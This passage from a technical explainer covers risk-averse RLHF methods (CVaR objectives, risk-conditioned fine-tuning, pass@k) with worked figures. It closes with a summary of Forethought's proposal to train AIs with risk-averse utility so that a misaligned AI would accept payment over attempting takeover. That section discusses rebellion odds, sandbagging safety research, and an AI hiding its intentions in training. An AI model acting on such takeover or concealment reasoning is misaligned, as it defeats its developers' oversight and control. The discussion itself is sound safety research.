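Over three runs of GPT-2, the score on the hardest prompts rose from 1.69 to 2.06 for Wikipedia comments and from 2.56 to 2.83 for web text. Both gains were much larger than the variation between runs. For reviews, the score rose from −1.16 to −0.44, but the runs varied more, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51.

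As in Safety Gym, the cautious version had the better average, so ordinary training had stopped short of the best average it could reach. The GPT-J runs stopped early because a 24-hour limit let them cover only 70% of the training data. The cautious models may also have been freer to change. The program adjusts β to keep drift near a target. Chaudhary and colleagues list the same target for both methods, but the risk-averse version measures drift only on the pairs it keeps. Comparing the methods at equal drift over all prompts would show how much of the gain comes from the selection itself.

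The hardest prompts in these results are those that scored worst before the model added any text, such as the openings of scathing reviews. The scores are averages over responses to those prompts, so they don't measure how often the model responds badly to an ordinary prompt.

Perplexity is also an indirect measure, because Chaudhary and colleagues calculated it on a fixed set of positive or non-toxic human texts. It therefore measures how well a model still predicts such texts rather than how well its own writing reads. Risk-averse training raised perplexity by 4 to 7% compared with ordinary RLHF. Making GPT-2 more cautious on the reviews by lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 increased its average score from 1.57 to 1.76 and its perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

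One of their sample outputs shows a gap in the reward specification. The prompt calls a movie awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continues with "was fantastic and I loved". The sentiment classifier rewards this praise but cannot penalize the review for contradicting itself.

### One model for many risk levels

Risk-Averse RLHF needs a separate training run for each α. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes α as an input, much like the risk-conditioned robots of Choi and colleagues. They use the per-prompt tail, maximising the CVaR of G for each prompt, averaged over prompts and risk levels. They describe Risk-Averse RLHF as having the same per-prompt objective, although its program ranks pairs from different prompts against one another.

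The tail for a single prompt is hard to estimate, because four responses include, on average, only 0.4 from the worst tenth. Liu and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict a threshold c from the prompt and α, using Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR. The updates to c work like quantile regression at level α, so c settles at the VaR for that prompt.

Let S again be the direction that makes a response more likely. The policy gradient multiplies S by

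c − (c − G)₊/α − (β/α)·1{G ≤ c},

where the last factor is 1 for a response at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. The first term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't change the average step. The second is the familiar shortfall. The third arises because G depends on the response's own probability: making a bad response less likely also reduces its drift penalty. With α = 0.1, β = 0.1, c = 2 and G = −1, the last two terms come to −30 and −1. Liu and colleagues prove that the method converges to a stationary point, which need not be the best policy.

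The model has five sets of adjustments to its attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another. A small network blends the five according to the desired risk level α, so that changing α changes the model's behaviour. This adds about 1% to the parameters and 8% to the training time. Writing the risk level into the prompt instead worked less well.

They trained the model at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at the levels in between. The table shows the CVaR of two scores for Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, averaged over five random seeds. Higher values are better.

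| Training | Harmlessness, α = 0.2 | Harmlessness, α = 0.8 | Sentiment, α = 0.2 | Sentiment, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each tested α | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Fixed at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

The adjustable model nearly matches models trained separately for each level. But on harmlessness, the model fixed at α = 0.1 also nearly matches them, and the remaining differences are smaller than the variation between seeds. The web-text task gave a similar result. On these two tasks, a developer could use the most cautious model and would have little reason to adjust the level.

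Only the sentiment task gives a clear reason to adjust α, and its figures can't all be accurate. The model fixed at α = 0.9 averages 0.69 over its worst 60% of responses and 0.89 over its worst 80%. The responses in the second group but not the first would have to average (0.8 × 0.89 − 0.6 × 0.69)/0.2 = 1.49, but the score is a probability and can't exceed 1. Noise could explain the discrepancy, since the standard deviations between seeds are about 0.25.

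Liu and colleagues also had a larger language model, Gemma 4 31B, judge the outputs. It rated the separately trained models' outputs as more harmless in 52 to 56% of comparisons. They report that the adjustable model also performs about as well as separately trained ones with Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Every level tested in the table lies between levels used in training. A theorem in the paper bounds the error at such levels by ε + 2Lh, where ε is the error at the trained levels, h is the largest gap between them, and L is an upper limit on how quickly the values change with α. The bound doesn't apply below the lowest trained level, here 0.1, so it doesn't cover α = 0.01.

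### The same best policy at every risk level

There is a deeper reason to doubt that α controls caution in this method. For a single prompt, let M be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. The policy that maximises the average of G is

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / M.

Substituting this into the formula for G gives

G = r − β ln(exp(r/β)/M) = β ln M,

which is the same for every response. The likelier a good response has become, the more the penalty takes from it, and at the optimum the two effects cancel exactly. With no spread in G, its CVaR equals its average at every α. No other policy can do better, because a policy's CVaR never exceeds its average and no policy has an average above β ln M. The best policy for ordinary RLHF is therefore also the best policy for Liu and colleagues' objective, whatever the value of α.

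For example, suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives a good response (r = 1) half the time and a bad one (r = 0) the other half. The best policy gives the good response with probability 0.73, and G is 0.62 for both responses.

The models in the table did behave differently, so the cause must be something other than the ideal solution, such as training that ended early or a network too small to represent it. In this method, α mainly changes which mistakes the model corrects first during training.

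Applying CVaR to the score alone and subtracting the drift penalty separately would make α affect the result even with perfect training. In the example, at α = 0.5, the optimal probability of the good response would rise from 0.73 to 0.88.

### What these experiments leave untested

The experiments cover common harms, although rare ones motivate this work. Training on the review task used about 25,000 responses, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses would appear two or three times. A CVaR over the worst 10% or 40% of responses would give those few failures little influence among thousands of mildly negative responses.

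The tasks are also short. The model writes one piece of text, and a classifier reads all of it. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test question answering, let alone conversation. Liu and colleagues' harmlessness task covers 19 categories of harmful response, but the harms are confined to what the model writes.

Neither set of experiments involves agents that use tools, such as a model that edits files, sends messages or makes purchases over many steps. Results on movie reviews therefore don't show whether reweighting would make such an agent more careful. The agent's outcomes depend on events outside its own sampling, such as a website failing or a person replying unexpectedly. It can also take an early step that it can't undo later. The reward model may receive only the final report, in which case the reward won't reflect harm that the report omits, such as a deleted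 folder.

Liu and colleagues also leave open how to choose α for a real application and whether people would agree with the classifiers. They warn that an adjustable model lets users make it less cautious, and they recommend restricting α to a tested range in medicine, law and similar fields.

### Favouring the best responses instead

Training for mathematics and programming often gives the best samples more weight instead, because a program may be able to check several attempts and discard the failures. Takakura and colleagues use a formula in which best-of-N selection multiplies the probability of a response at quantile τ of the score distribution by N·τ^(N−1). At N = 8, the best tenth of responses gets 57% of the weight and the worst half gets 0.4%.

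A related training objective, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. It can reverse the ranking of two models:

| Model | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the problems, never the others | 50% | 50% |
| Solves any problem in 30% of attempts | 30% | 94% |

The pass@k objective rewards the best of k attempts, but it concentrates training on hard problems. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, pass@k rises with p at a rate of k(1 − p)^(k−1). For eight attempts, that rate is 3.8 at p = 0.1 and almost zero at p = 0.9, so problems the model already solves have little effect on training. Risk-Averse RLHF also directs training towards the hardest prompts, but within each prompt it gives more weight to the worst responses rather than the best.

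Favouring the best samples can also preserve variety. In an example from Takakura and colleagues, a response is a number between 0 and 1. One reward is highest at 0 and the other is highest at 1. A model trained on the average of the two rewards always answers 0.5 and earns 0.75 under either. If a user will draw two responses and keep the one that scores higher on their own reward, the best model spreads its answers evenly over the range, and the user's expected reward is 0.83.

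These gains depend on failed attempts doing no harm. This is true of wrong proofs, which can be discarded, but not of emails to a customer, because an agent that has sent eight different ones can't unsend the seven worst.

### Safe outputs and safe preferences

A model trained on its worst toxicity scores learns to write more politely. The training program uses the risk measure to select which responses the model learns from, but the finished model need not apply anything like that measure to its own decisions. If the model is offered a choice between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing, there is no particular reason to expect it to choose differently from a model trained on averages.

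Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training that second kind of caution directly. A future AI system might be misaligned, pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, and might try to seize control from them. Developers could pay it to cooperate, but if it is risk-neutral about resources and sees a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it would ask for more than half the universe, which nobody could afford or credibly promise.

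Forethought therefore suggests training AIs so that each additional dollar matters less to them than the last. The recommended utility function for wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−λw),

the exponential curve behind the entropic risk measure, here applied to the AI's own wealth. With λ = 0.01 per dollar, the AI takes the $40. Its choices also don't change as it gets richer.

Even control of the universe has a utility of at most 1 on this scale, so a rebellion with a 50% chance of success has an expected utility of about 0.5. Suppose the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. Cooperation then has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 at $394. If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. The argument fails if the AI thinks people are less likely to keep the promise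 than the rebellion is to succeed. If it gives the promise a 49% chance, for example, no payment is large enough.

Too much caution can make an AI steal. An AI with a 99% chance of successfully stealing $10 would wait for the $394 instead at λ = 0.01, but would steal once λ exceeds about 0.07. A much less cautious AI might still be affordable. At λ = 0.000001 the payment rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which Forethought considers reasonable for very capable labour.

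Such an AI could still take sensible risks on an employer's behalf, because it is cautious only about its own wealth. Hedge funds similarly use bonuses to get cautious traders to take risks with the fund's money. Paying a misaligned AI might also persuade it to do safety research properly instead of deliberately doing it badly. If a task would lower its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe as payment, while the cautious one would accept $1.99.

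One objection is that wages could fund a rebellion. Forethought replies that small sums add little power to an AI that may already be running companies, while giving it something to lose. Another objection is that AIs shouldn't care about money at all. Forethought responds that resources help with almost any goal, so training may be unable to remove the desire for them and would do better to shape it. Training for caution might also change a model's character in unexpected ways, as when training on insecure code made models deceptive. Forethought recommends experiments to test for this.

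The hardest objection is that a powerful enough AI could be nearly sure of winning. An AI guaranteed $800 would rebel only if it rated its chance of success above 99.97%, but a sufficiently powerful one might do so, and a cautious AI could wait until it was that confident. Forethought accepts that payment won't restrain an AI that is more confident of winning than of being paid. It proposes making deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could reveal their misalignment and help align their successors.

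The proposal also depends on risk aversion learned from small gambles carrying over to choices with enormous stakes, which no training run can safely include. An AI that was already planning to rebel could choose cautiously in training to hide its intentions. Forethought is cautiously optimistic because many different attitudes to risk would be safe enough and cautious choices are easy to reward accurately. As a first step, it suggests that developers measure how risk-averse their current models are.

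Even if the training works, the AI will be cautious only about its own resources. For example, a robot that values its wages will still knock over a plant if doing so doesn't reduce them.
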